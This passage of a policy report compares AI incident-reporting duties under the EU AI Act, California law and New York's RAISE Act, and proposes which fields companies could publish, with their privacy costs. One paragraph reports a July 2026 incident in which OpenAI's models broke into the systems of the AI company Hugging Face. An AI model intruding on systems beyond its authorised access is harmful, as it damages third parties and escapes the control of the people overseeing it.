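| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, or 10 after a death | 15 days | 72 hours |
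| Hours or users | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Status | High-risk rules start in December 2027 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, in the version of the Act amended in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse "relevant data" on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Hours of use would fit that description, but the article doesn't mention them. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans, and it could still include hours of use there.

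Articles 72 and 73 took effect in August 2026, but they can have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. Those rules start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The list includes software that evaluates what pupils have learned, but not companion apps or general chatbots. The maker of a homework tool that grades pupils might have to report serious incidents when the maker of a companion app does not. The law itself would then make reporting more likely for the homework tool than for the companion app.

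Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI told the office about the July 2026 incident in which its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that future incidents like this may not be reportable. Mengesha and colleagues add that EU reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them.

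California and New York require incident reports to include the same four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model (legal text on CounselStack; New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). Both laws are about catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so a teenager's self-harm after months of talking to a companion app would normally fall outside them.

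New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The public will see little of what companies report. A California Legislature analysis describes an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, starting on January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later, and the reports themselves will be exempt from public-records requests, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

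Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting and that AI incidents still lack common standards. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens when others deploy it. With a companion app, for example, the company that trained the model may never see the conversations.

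### What a usable release would contain

None of these designs requires companies to publish chat transcripts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates what an incident report should include from what companies should keep for investigators who ask. In the same way, companies could publish the fields below and keep for investigators the account records that link a harm to earlier use.

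| Field | What it is for | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| **For each incident** | | |
| Product, model version and week of the harm | Matching harms to exposure | Low, unless the case is already in the news |
| Type and severity of harm, by a fixed rule | Counting the same thing everywhere | High, because it is health information |
| Age group and signs of distress before the harm | Placing the case in a stratum | High, especially for teenagers |
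| Hours of use that day and that month, in broad bands | Testing whether long use matters | Moderate, since it reveals habits |
| How the company found out | Estimating reporting bias | Low, though it can expose a complainant |
| **For each month of use** | | |
| Hours, sessions and users, by product and country | Calculating basic rates | Almost none, but it reveals business secrets |
| Hours by age group, distress and time into the session | Standardisation | Low if small groups are merged, but software must first scan private chats |
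| Labels for a random sample of hours, with the sampling fraction | Case-control studies and audits | Moderate, because someone must check some of the text |
| Dates and order of feature releases | Staggered comparisons | None |

Rounding hours to the nearest 10,000 would make it harder to identify anyone and would barely change a rate based on millions of hours. Incident reports are much harder to anonymise, because there are few of them and a newspaper may already have named the person involved.
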